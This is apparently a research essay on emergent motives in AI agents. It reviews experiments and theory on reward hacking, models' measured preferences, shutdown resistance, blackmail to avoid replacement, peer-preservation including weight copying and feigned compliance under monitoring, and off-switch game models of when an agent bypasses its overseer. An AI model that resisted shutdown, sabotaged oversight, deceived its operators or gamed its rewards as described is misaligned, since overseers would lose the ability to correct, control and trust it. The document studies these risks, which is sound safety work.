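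In the hardest task, the agent received 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With both rewards, it succeeded about 30% of the time, yet it almost never left the first level. It waited thousands of turns for a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. While the agent was hallucinating, other monsters appeared to it as different characters. It stopped fighting and stayed near one, and if that monster happened to look like the oracle, the game counted the task as complete.

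An agent trained only on the task reward never found this trick. Klissarov and his colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can produce unwanted behaviour together even if each leads to acceptable behaviour separately. The name slightly obscures the fault in the task reward, which already rewarded the agent for a hallucinated oracle. The intrinsic reward gave the agent the survival skills it needed to exploit that fault. When the researchers counted only successes without hallucination, the agent trained on the combined reward still succeeded, though less often.

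The result also depended on the wording of the instructions given to Llama 2, which few designers would think important. When the researchers reworded the instructions without much changing their meaning, Llama 2's preferences changed, and so did the intrinsic reward. The agent then learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. No one could have predicted from the prompts which agent would eat the mold.

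### Reward hacking in language models

The hallucinating agent is an example of reward hacking, one of the sources of unwanted drives that Steinhardt described. Language models can also hack their rewards when automatic checkers grade their solutions to mathematical or programming tasks. A model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such behaviour partly to training that compresses complex human values into a single score or pass mark. It argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of local bugs, because large models can reason about how people evaluate them.

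When a model fakes a test result in ordinary training, its motive is hard to infer. It might want a high score, or it might only have learned a habit of producing whatever output passes. Turner's definition suggests distinguishing the two by offering the model a choice between finishing the task without reward and getting the reward without finishing.

Researchers also worry about emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of misbehaviour begins to misbehave in unrelated situations. A model that faked only programming tests could be responding to a specific incentive. It would be better evidence of a drive if the model also began to deceive users about medical advice, even though training did not reward this.

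### Preferences that look like values

A more direct way to look for motives is to ask a model what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to choose one outcome from each pair. The researchers drew the pairs from 500 outcomes and presented each pair in both orders.

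They tested whether the answers were coherent. Coherent preferences contain no cycles like the one among three cities in Omohundro's example. Answering at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. The largest models produced one in less than 1% of sets.

If preferences are coherent, a utility function can represent them by giving each outcome a number. Mazeika and colleagues allowed for inconsistent answers by treating the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

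P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. This formula predicted the choices of larger models better. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, and they found that larger models valued a gamble at closer to the average of its possible outcomes.

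Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by force and more opposed to future changes in their preferences. The researchers measured this opposition by asking about futures in which the model's ranking of two outcomes had reversed. They defined the severity of a reversal as the difference between the two outcomes' utilities. Larger models were less willing to accept severe reversals, though the researchers say this does not show that present models resist changes to their values.

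Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenged the finding about human lives. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on rating scales with and without a neutral answer. The model favoured some countries when the scale had no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair when it had one. In other tests with five models, changing the order of the answers, or asking for a number rather than words, often shifted the results by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

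A model may give a neutral answer because it is indifferent or because it was trained to be tactful, so the answer doesn't prove that the leaning is absent. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they used a different calculation from Mazeika's and ran only a limited set of experiments. Their neutral option also doesn't explain why larger models became more coherent across hundreds of other outcomes. But coherence doesn't prove that a model cares about the outcomes. A person who valued all lives equally, and had to choose, might always pick the country that comes first in the alphabet. Those answers would contain no cycles, and a utility function would fit them perfectly.

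Whether these preferences guide behaviour matters more than whether they are coherent. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This test still measured only the models' answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between measured preferences and behaviour. It cites another 2026 study, in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A model may therefore express a preference for an outcome without working harder to bring it about.

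Other recent work suggests that a single utility function is too simple to describe a model's preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models' choices between risky investments rarely formed cycles. But adding an option that was plainly worse than another often changed the relative odds of choosing each of the original two, which shouldn't happen if each option has a fixed value. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several underlying rankings predict models' choices better than one, across questions as different as which joke is funnier and whom to sacrifice in a moral dilemma.

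Researchers are also changing how they question models. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses five wordings of each question and lets models answer "equal preference" or "depends", while *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compares answers with and without written reasoning. The evidence so far supports stable leanings in many kinds of choice, but does not yet show that these leanings are drives that shape what a model does over a long task.

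### Whether safe motives must be human-like

If training leaves tendencies that nobody chose, some may be very unlike human motives. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from this possibility that advanced AI would be catastrophic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that a system with alien motives can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter".

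Carlsmith accepts that alien motives would be dangerous in a system that tried extremely hard to achieve some long-term outcome, because even a small difference from what people want could have enormous effects. Human-like motives with small flaws would be dangerous for the same reason. But he doesn't think developers need to build such systems. He is particularly hopeful about AI systems with intermediate abilities, which could help people make later systems safe.

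In CoinRun, an agent with a drive to run right is safe on any level where the coin is at the end, however strange its motive. Carlsmith's approach therefore has the advantage that developers don't have to reproduce human values inside a network. But they do have to know which inputs matter and how the system will behave on them, and a drive like this one stays hidden until the agent meets an input where following the drive doesn't complete the task. Developers may also find it hard to avoid giving agents long-term aims if customers want agents that can pursue a project for months.

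## Self-preservation in language-model agents: what the experiments show

Since 2025, several research groups have put language-model agents in situations where someone is about to switch off a model, and some of the agents have interfered with the shutdown. In most of these experiments, a model reads a prompt that describes its situation, writes out some reasoning, and chooses an action, such as running a command on a computer. The share of runs with interference ranges from almost none to nearly all, and changing one sentence of the prompt can change it a great deal. An agent that interferes may have acquired a drive to keep existing, but there are at least three other explanations.

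### Four explanations

Like Omohundro's chess robot, a model with an unfinished task has an incentive to keep running. If that incentive is why it blocks a shutdown, it should stop resisting once the task is done.

Resistance may also result from uncertainty about what the user wants. A model told to solve ten problems, but also to accept a shutdown after the third, has to infer which instruction matters more. If this uncertainty causes the resistance, stating which instruction takes priority should eliminate it.

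A language model that appears to protect itself may be imitating the human writing it learned from. In that writing, people who face death usually fight it, and computers in science fiction often do the same. If the model is continuing the kind of story that its prompt resembles, its behaviour should depend on the tone of the prompt, even when the facts stay the same.

Training may instead have left the model with a drive for continued existence. Such a model would resist shutdown in many situations, whether or not it had work to do. It would also give up other things to stay on, and resist a permanent shutdown more than a brief one.

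| Explanation | What should end the resistance | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | The shutdown comes after the task is complete. | The prompt becomes more dramatic. |
| Ambiguous instructions | The prompt says that shutdown comes first. | The shutdown becomes permanent. |
| Imitation of human text | The prompt presents shutdown as routine. | The task is already complete. |
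| Drive for continued existence | The model will soon be running again. | The task is complete and the wording is neutral. |

These explanations can overlap, because a model could acquire a real drive to survive by learning to imitate human text. A model that imitated a frightened character in nearly every situation would also be hard to tell apart from one with such a drive, and it would cause its operators the same problems.

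### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the best-known shutdown experiments and described them in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. A model worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when the prompt had told it to allow the shutdown. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, resisted less often.

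Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar environment and varied the instructions. The shutdown message arrived with the third problem, before the model had handed in any answers. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so a model that first looked around or tried to save its answers failed. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two groups' rates are not comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro went through 1,000 runs in each condition:

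| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| A statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same statement, plus notice that a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| No statement about precedence, but the shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

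The team also tested o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, under the last three conditions, with 500 runs each, and found no resistance. This doesn't prove that the true rate of resistance is zero. If a model resisted with probability p, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% if p exceeds about 0.3%. Any resistance under these exact prompts is therefore probably rare.

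The last condition is the hardest to reconcile with a survival drive. The model had finished its work and never resisted shutdown, even though the prompt gave shutdown no special priority. The threat of wiping and replacement is weaker evidence, because the same prompt also put shutdown above everything else. It shows that any drive to survive was weaker than the tendency to follow a clear instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for survival might remain and that this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

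The experiment is less good at showing whether the model fails to comply with shutdown because its task is unfinished or because its instructions are ambiguous. Both explanations predict that it will comply once the task is over. Telling the model that shutdown comes first removes the ambiguity, but also changes what it is supposed to achieve. The model's written reasoning helps somewhat, because whenever the model was warned and still didn't comply, it wrote that it had to complete the task or at least save its progress.

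Gemini 2.5 Pro also often suspected a trick. Another copy of the model classified its reasoning, and people checked a sample of the judgements. Without a warning, the model wondered in 33% of non-compliant runs (about 310 of 930) whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With a warning, it did so in 89% (about 140 of 160). The warning therefore removed most of the failures, and in most of those that remained, the model suspected that the message was part of a puzzle. The researchers compare this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, where a player might well assume that the voice is part of the game.

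Palisade also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. The Google DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording in its own environment and found that it worked less well than the team's wording. Palisade's researchers still attribute much of the behaviour to a tendency to complete tasks, so the two groups disagree less about the motive than about how reliably a better prompt removes the resistance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also seem to have been trying to succeed at their task, since the evaluation group METR reported in August that they hoped to learn how their scorer worked. stol.it's *Ein Weckruf* also relates this.

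A critic commenting on the Google DeepMind post was not reassured, arguing that a model that works out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task is already doing the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. The model could repeat that reasoning in every session without having any lasting goal. In the critic's view, a prompt that gives shutdown priority corrects only that behaviour, and the same model might still, for example, report its user to the government.

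One of the researchers replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model takes its goal from the prompt, developers can add an overriding rule in ordinary language, such as never to do anything that its creators would disapprove of if they understood it fully. Such a rule might not override a goal that the model carried from one context to another. The disagreement is therefore about whether one general rule can prevent harmful methods that nobody listed. The researcher conceded that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would probably not have stopped the resistance here, because the model didn't know what the user intended. This supports the critic's position, though perhaps only for strange situations like this one.

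Another commenter pointed to a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, whose results are harder to explain by an unfinished task. Its agents learned that a company planned to replace them and found evidence that the executive responsible was having an affair. Most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the replacement had the same priorities as they did. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others invented a rule that permitted blackmail or refused to believe that the new system would keep the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up. The models may also have been imitating fiction, since affairs, secrets and deadlines are common in thrillers.

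### Energy, poison and treasure

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct*, replaced the shutdown with starvation. They adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food, and let language models control the agents. On a 30-by-30 grid, moving used 2 units of energy, standing still used 1, and each energy source supplied 50. Agents died when they ran out of energy. They could share energy, use 150 units to produce offspring, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt described these rules but included no instruction to survive.

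In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials, although it was starving too. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

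The researchers then added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They interpret the fall in GPT-4o's rate as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. The fall could equally be evidence of imitation, with the model following whatever story the prompt suggested. The added sentence should also have little effect on a drive to survive, since the agent's energy still runs out.

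The test also appears to have used only six trials per condition, since every rate is a multiple of one sixth and the averages for sharing fit that number. GPT-4o apparently attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had made no difference, a gap this large would still arise about 8% of the time.

Another experiment tested whether agents would carry out a task that would kill them. The agent had to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. In one version the way was safe, and in the other the prompt said the agent would have to cross poison and would die soon after stepping on it. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku went for the treasure in every safe trial, but in only a third of the trials with poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went for it in every trial of both versions.

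This experiment does not cleanly test the first explanation, because even an agent that cares only about its task has no reason to accept the danger if the poison would kill it before it collects the treasure. GPT-4.1 advanced 14 squares on average when the way was safe and only 6.7 when it was poisoned, perhaps because the poison killed it before it arrived. A cleaner test would let the agent deliver the treasure and die afterwards, since an agent that wanted only to finish would still go, while one with a strong drive to survive would stay away.

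The prompt set no survival goal, but its framing also invited the model to write as a living creature would. It told the agent that it could "attack and kill" others, recorded its age as "steps survived", listed its descendants and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". The researchers got similar results with milder words for killing, but the rest of the framing remained. They attribute the behaviour to human text, which is full of reasoning about survival. Their experiment can't confirm this, because every model they tested had learned from such text.

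### Adding the motive and reversing the roles

One way to test the imitation theory is to train a model on more text of the relevant kind. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes such an experiment, which used supervised fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The examples contained arguments that the model's continued operation was worth preserving. In one, the model is asked whether it is alive. It says that it isn't alive biologically, then explains that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. A "stripped" version of the examples left out the model's personal stake but still recommended keeping the system and listed the practical losses.

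The researchers tested the resulting models in 36 new scenarios. A second model talked to each of them for up to eight turns, and a third scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or action. Full examples that included the personal stake produced the strongest effect. One conversation that scored 8 contained clear arguments for the model's survival, but no refusal or deception. So a tendency to argue for survival can spread from short written examples to longer conversations. But the examples were far more concentrated than ordinary text, and arguing against a shutdown is very different from blocking one.

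*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the motive without threatening the model in the middle of a task. The model must recommend whether to replace one AI system with another. In one version the prompt casts it as the system now in use, and in the other as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is then

SPR = share of cases with "keep" as the current system and "replace" as the candidate

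Suppose the system in use scores 80% on some measure and the candidate to replace it scores 81%. A model that always prefers the better scorer will recommend replacement whether it is the system in use or the candidate, and one biased against change will recommend keeping the old system in both roles. The rate excludes both because it counts only models whose advice changes with their role. These models invented costs of switching when they were in use, and dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate.

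The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than 2% better, which suggests that it sways close decisions but is much weaker than a determination to survive no matter what. The test rules out an unfinished task as the explanation more convincingly than the Sugarscape experiment does, and its design should also cancel out a general preference for the familiar. It doesn't rule out imitation, because human job candidates and office-holders argue for themselves in the same way, and a model that only spoke for whichever role it occupied would get a high score.

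### Protecting other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz report that models also protect one another, which a drive for self-preservation would not obviously lead them to do. They told each model about its past interactions with another AI system, the peer, and gave it a task that could lead to the peer's shutdown. No instruction mentioned protecting the peer, but all eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, protected it in some cases. The models gave misleading information, interfered with shutdown, pretended to comply when they expected monitoring, or tried to copy the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) to another machine.

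The rate reached 99% in the most extreme case, but this maximum is little guide to how a typical model behaves. Models protected cooperative peers more often, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. They protected themselves more when a peer was present.

The goal of finishing the assigned task is a poor explanation for this behavior, because protecting the peer meant failing at that task. Such failures could matter in practice because some companies are starting to have one AI agent supervise and assess another's work (Fortune, 2026).

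The Berkeley group has suggested several motives. One is imitation of the human instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers. Another, quoted in Fortune, is "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". According to a summary from Duke University (2026), a model trained not to cause harm may wrongly extend this rule to the deletion of another AI system. Unlike the four explanations above, this one starts from a motive that developers instilled deliberately, and only its extension to machines is emergent. If this explanation is correct, a model would protect a peer even at some disadvantage to itself. A useful control would replace the peer with a valuable database, which a model might hesitate to delete without seeing it as a victim.

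Yang's 2026 conference paper, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, measures how mentioning a peer affects a model's decisions about its own shutdown. Four models faced shutdown decisions in three conditions: about themselves with no peer mentioned, about themselves with a peer mentioned, and about a peer. GPT-4o protected itself in 1% of trials when no peer was mentioned and in 43% when one was. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. If mentioning a peer had made no difference, changes this large would occur by chance less than once in ten trillion experiments.

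This is hard to reconcile with a simple survival drive, since the model had as much to lose when it was alone. The peer may have revealed a drive that was already there, for example by suggesting that resistance was possible. The near-zero rates without a peer would then show how easily ordinary tests miss a drive. But the peer also turned a decision about a program into a scene with two characters, and that should affect how an imitator behaves. Yang's result alone doesn't show whether the model had a survival drive or was imitating.

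Yang also identifies three profiles in how the models responded: strategic override (working around the decision), normative refusal (objecting on principle) and full compliance. Averaging all three would hide a difference that matters in practice, because an operator can see an open refusal and respond to it. Yang uses the step from protecting oneself to protecting others to organise the evidence, and doesn't claim that any family of models develops in that order.

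A supplement to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up to earlier work on six shutdown scenarios, describes tests that address some of these doubts. The researchers reproduced the behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools for running coding agents, which makes it less likely to be a product of one artificial environment. They also added explicit instructions to comply, either in the user's prompt or in a company policy. According to the paper's full title, the models defied user instructions, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Another scenario forced a model to choose between its peer and the peer's trusted human partner. Such choices are particularly informative because a rescue that requires no sacrifice is little evidence of how strong a motive is.

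### Agents with nothing else to do

The broadest test so far comes from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford. etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which draws on a report by the technology site Golem.de, describes groups of agents in which one was due to be shut down. The agents had only to explore their environment, so a shutdown could not interrupt any assigned work. Across 17 models, agents sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

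In the study's main figure, the agents protected a partner, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether a model would protect itself. It is still sometimes described as self-preservation. Stuttgarter Zeitung, for example, headlined its interview with the study's lead researcher, Thilo Hagendorff, *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), or "AI agents sabotage their own shutdown and speak of murder".

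The control runs matter because agents that explore a computer may interfere with a shutdown mechanism out of clumsiness or curiosity. If such accidents were equally common in the main runs, they would explain 8.4 of the 38.3 percentage points and leave about 30 unexplained. An average of about 38% could also mean either that every model interfered in roughly two runs out of five, or that six or seven of the 17 interfered nearly every time and the others never did. The first case would point developers to something that all language models share, such as human text, and the second to differences in how companies train them.

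The researchers varied several conditions, and these are more informative than the headline rate:

| Change | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|
| The shutdown seems more final | Rises |
| More agents take part | Rises |
| The prompt forbids interference | Falls, but not to zero |
| The agent facing shutdown is a stranger | Falls |
| The prompt presents shutdown as routine | Falls considerably across all models |
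| The agents have an unrelated task | Stops almost completely |
| The task itself triggers the shutdown | Rises again |

An unfinished task can't explain the main result unless exploring counts as one, and exploration doesn't obviously depend on keeping a partner running. Ambiguity explains part of it. Some agents stopped interfering when the prompt forbade it, so they may have assumed before that they were free to do as they liked. Others carried on, and a ban leaves little room for misunderstanding. (An agent might still have taken the ban for part of a puzzle, as Gemini did with its shutdown message.)

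The most surprising result is that an unrelated task distracted the agents from protecting their partners. A strong drive to protect them should have survived a little paperwork. It seems more likely that agents with no particular job looked for something worth doing, and an approaching shutdown was the most striking thing they found. Such behaviour would be emergent, because nobody specified it, but weak enough that any definite instruction could displace it.

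This is reassuring for an agent that only handles customers' invoices. It is less reassuring for one that supervises other agents and switches them off when necessary, because sabotage rose again when the task itself led to the shutdown. This also fits a remark Hagendorff made in September 2026. Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher Hagendorff* reports that he called efforts to align AI with human goals "extremely successful", but made an exception for systems of many agents that set their own goals. Agents told only to look around come close to that description.

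The effect of group size needs care. The reported figure is a share of runs, and a run may count as sabotage if just one agent interferes. Suppose each agent independently interferes with probability p. The chance that at least one of n agents does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each agent independently has a 10% chance of interfering, the chance that at least one does is 19% for two agents and 41% for five. The group's rate more than doubles even though no agent has become more inclined to interfere. To show that the presence of other agents changes how each agent behaves, as it seems to in Yang's experiment, researchers would need to compare the rate per agent.

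According to the Bulgarian news report *ИИ иска право на самозащита* ("AI wants the right to self-defence"), some agents explained their actions by writing about a right to self-defence. One described the shutdown as attempted murder because it would destroy data tied to the other system's identity and memory. Some models also discussed how to avoid setting off alerts. The researchers stress that none of this means the agents are conscious. A model that draws on human stories would be expected to talk of murder, so such talk is weak evidence that the agents were imitating those stories. But an agent's next action depends partly on what it has already written, so a model that has just called a shutdown murder may then act accordingly.

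The effects of finality and routine are harder to interpret because the competing explanations predict the same behavior. A final shutdown sounds more like death, so an imitator should resist it more. It also removes more of the future, so an agent with a real drive for continued existence, or one that cared about its partner's, should resist it more too. The occupancy robot, which was not trained on stories, tolerates a short interruption and avoids a permanent one. Presenting shutdown as routine makes it less dramatic and also suggests that the agent will soon be running again, so all of these agents should resist it less.

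Researchers could test whether agents respond to the story or to the stakes by varying tone and permanence independently. One group of agents would read a dry maintenance notice that a partner's only copy will be deleted tonight. Another would read a moving farewell before a restart that takes five minutes. More resistance to the restart would mean that the agents were responding to the story, while more resistance to the deletion would mean that they were responding to what their partner stood to lose. The same design with the agent's own shutdown would test for a drive to survive. The Google DeepMind team tried something close to the dry notice when it told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced, and the model complied every time. But that prompt also ranked shutdown above every other instruction, so the experiment still needs a version without that ranking.

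## How emergent motives can make an agent harder to control

Experiments show how often agents resist shutdown under the conditions tested. To predict what other agents will do, researchers also need an explanation of why an agent would resist.

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows people to oversee it, change it and shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015, when they looked for an objective that would make an agent accept shutdown without giving it a reason to switch itself off. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best result of that search was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

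### An argument with four premises

The argument that emergent motives make agents less corrigible runs as follows:

1. The agent has a motive that its designers did not set.
2. Human intervention would frustrate this motive.
3. The agent can foresee the intervention and its effect.
4. The agent can do something to prevent it.

The key-hoarding agent showed that agents can have motives nobody set, although the evidence for lasting drives in language models is weaker. But an agent can resist shutdown without such a motive. Omohundro's chess robot protects its switch to pursue a goal its designers chose. An emergent motive mainly makes the resistance harder to predict. Designers who know that a robot plays chess can work out when a shutdown would stop it from winning games, but designers who think their agent values opening chests won't expect it to defend a pile of keys.

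Whether an intervention frustrates a motive depends on the specific intervention and motive. Sending the delivery robot to a different parcel doesn't conflict with its tendency to avoid pits. A shutdown may not conflict with an agent's motives once its work is over, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never resisted one that came after it had handed in its answers. But retraining could remove the motive itself, so an agent that accepts being shut down might still resist retraining.

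An agent that people interrupt repeatedly can learn by trial and error, without foresight, to avoid the places where interruptions happen, much as a robot vacuum can learn to return to its charger. But it gets no second attempt after a permanent shutdown. To avoid one, it would have to predict the shutdown from what it knows, or have a policy that training had selected over many earlier runs.

Engineers have the most direct influence over what an agent can do about an intervention, because they can put the off switch out of its reach and limit the commands it can run. Both become harder as agents do more of their work on connected computers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

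Even if all four premises are true, the agent may not resist, because it can lose something else it values by resisting. A simple game shows how to weigh that loss against the gain.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take an action without asking the person, or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0.

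As an illustration, suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The person knows which, and presses the switch only if the action would do harm. The expected values are:

act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better because the person knows something that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide, and that it gains if it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to prefer waiting.

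Now suppose training has also left the robot with a motive to stay on, worth a bonus b whenever nobody switches it off:

act at once: 2 + b

wait: 6 + 0.6b

Acting at once is better for the robot when 0.4b is greater than 4, so it bypasses the person once b exceeds 10. These numbers are invented too. The two choices lead to different results only when the action is harmful. In that case, acting gives the robot b − 10 and waiting gives it 0, so the bonus has to exceed the harm that the person would have prevented.

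A weak motive could therefore make the robot bypass the person when the possible harm is small but not when it is large. If the harmful outcome were −1 instead of −10, any bonus above 1 would be enough to make the robot do this. In the game this affects only one decision, but a real robot that disables its switch when little is at stake has also disabled it for anything serious that comes later.

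A robot without a bonus may still stop deferring if it doubts the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so it is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9 − 10e, so it defers only to someone who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. Refusing to defer can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident will be equally unwilling to defer.

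Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then rarely know which action to propose. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. Real overseers also can't examine every proposal. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human attention as limited and studies when to use it.

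The person may also know less than the robot. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that a robot with private information can sometimes best help even a perfectly rational person by avoiding shutdown. For example, a robot's sensor might show that an action is safe, while the operator, who can't see the reading, would stop it. The robot would then help the operator by bypassing them, but an observer without the reading couldn't distinguish it from a robot with a motive to stay on.

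One way to stop a bonus from outweighing deference is to rank the robot's objectives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that a small set of ranked objectives can guarantee corrigibility in a version of the game with private information. If keeping the switch working ranks above the bonus, no bonus, however large, can make up for disabling the switch. The result is strong, but it assumes the agent has those objectives and doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. The argument about emergent motives starts with an agent that has acquired a motive its designers didn't specify.

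### Agents that value options or control

In the off-switch game, the robot's goal depends on what its action is worth to the person. An occupancy agent seeks varied actions regardless of what they are worth to the person, so the person's knowledge of that worth gives it no reason to defer.

Another invented example shows how large its incentive to resist can be. An operator is about to switch the agent off permanently, and the agent can prevent this by spending one move on blocking the switch. With a discount factor of 0.9, a future of free choices among four actions is worth 20 bits. The agent therefore compares:

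accept the shutdown: one last free choice = 2 bits

prevent it: 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 bits

A short-sighted agent with a discount factor of 0.5 has no such incentive, because preventing the shutdown and accepting it are then both worth 2 bits. Making the shutdown temporary helps less. With the original discount factor of 0.9, accepting a one-move pause is worth 2 + 0.9² × 20 = 18.2 bits, slightly more than preventing it. Accepting a two-move pause is worth only about 16.6 bits, so the agent would block the switch.

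Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that this kind of motive reaches much further. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, so they use a version called Self-AIXI, which learns by predicting its own actions. They connect a term in its objective to a formula for estimating empowerment, roughly:

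estimated empowerment = true empowerment − gap between the current policy and the best one

The gap shrinks to zero as the agent learns, so the agent's estimated empowerment rises to a maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an agent may seek power out of curiosity and a drive for control, as well as to gain later rewards. They warn that even an AI scientist motivated purely by curiosity could seek power.

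This is plausible for an agent that values empowerment, but the formula doesn't show that every ideal agent does. Closing the gap makes the estimate match the empowerment the agent already has, without moving the agent anywhere with more. A robot in the corner of the gridworld could close the gap completely and still have only 1.58 bits, and it would stay there if the best reward were in that corner. Hayashi and Takahashi add that earning reward often requires control, but this is the familiar instrumental argument rather than a separate source of power-seeking. They also present no experiments and acknowledge that they assume unlimited computing power.

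### The dangers of trying everything

Curiosity can threaten control even if an agent has no interest in power. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that are guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible in any computable world, given the position they have reached by then.

To keep this guarantee, the agent can never stop experimenting. Suppose it has pulled a lever 50 times and gained nothing. In some possible world that has been identical so far, the 51st pull brings the highest reward forever. An agent that never pulled the lever again would fail in that world, so it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after 51 pulls, and to every other course of action that the agent keeps getting the chance to take.

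Some of those actions may be fatal. If an action destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, this is about 37% after 100 attempts and less than 0.005% after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself. They assume that no course of action in the agent's actual world yields nearly perfect rewards forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring.

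The theorem covers any event, not just the agent's destruction. If the agent keeps getting opportunities to disable its off switch, it will eventually disable it or lose the opportunity. It doesn't need a motive to stay on, because disabling the switch is one more thing to try. To prevent this, engineers would have to put the switch permanently out of its reach.

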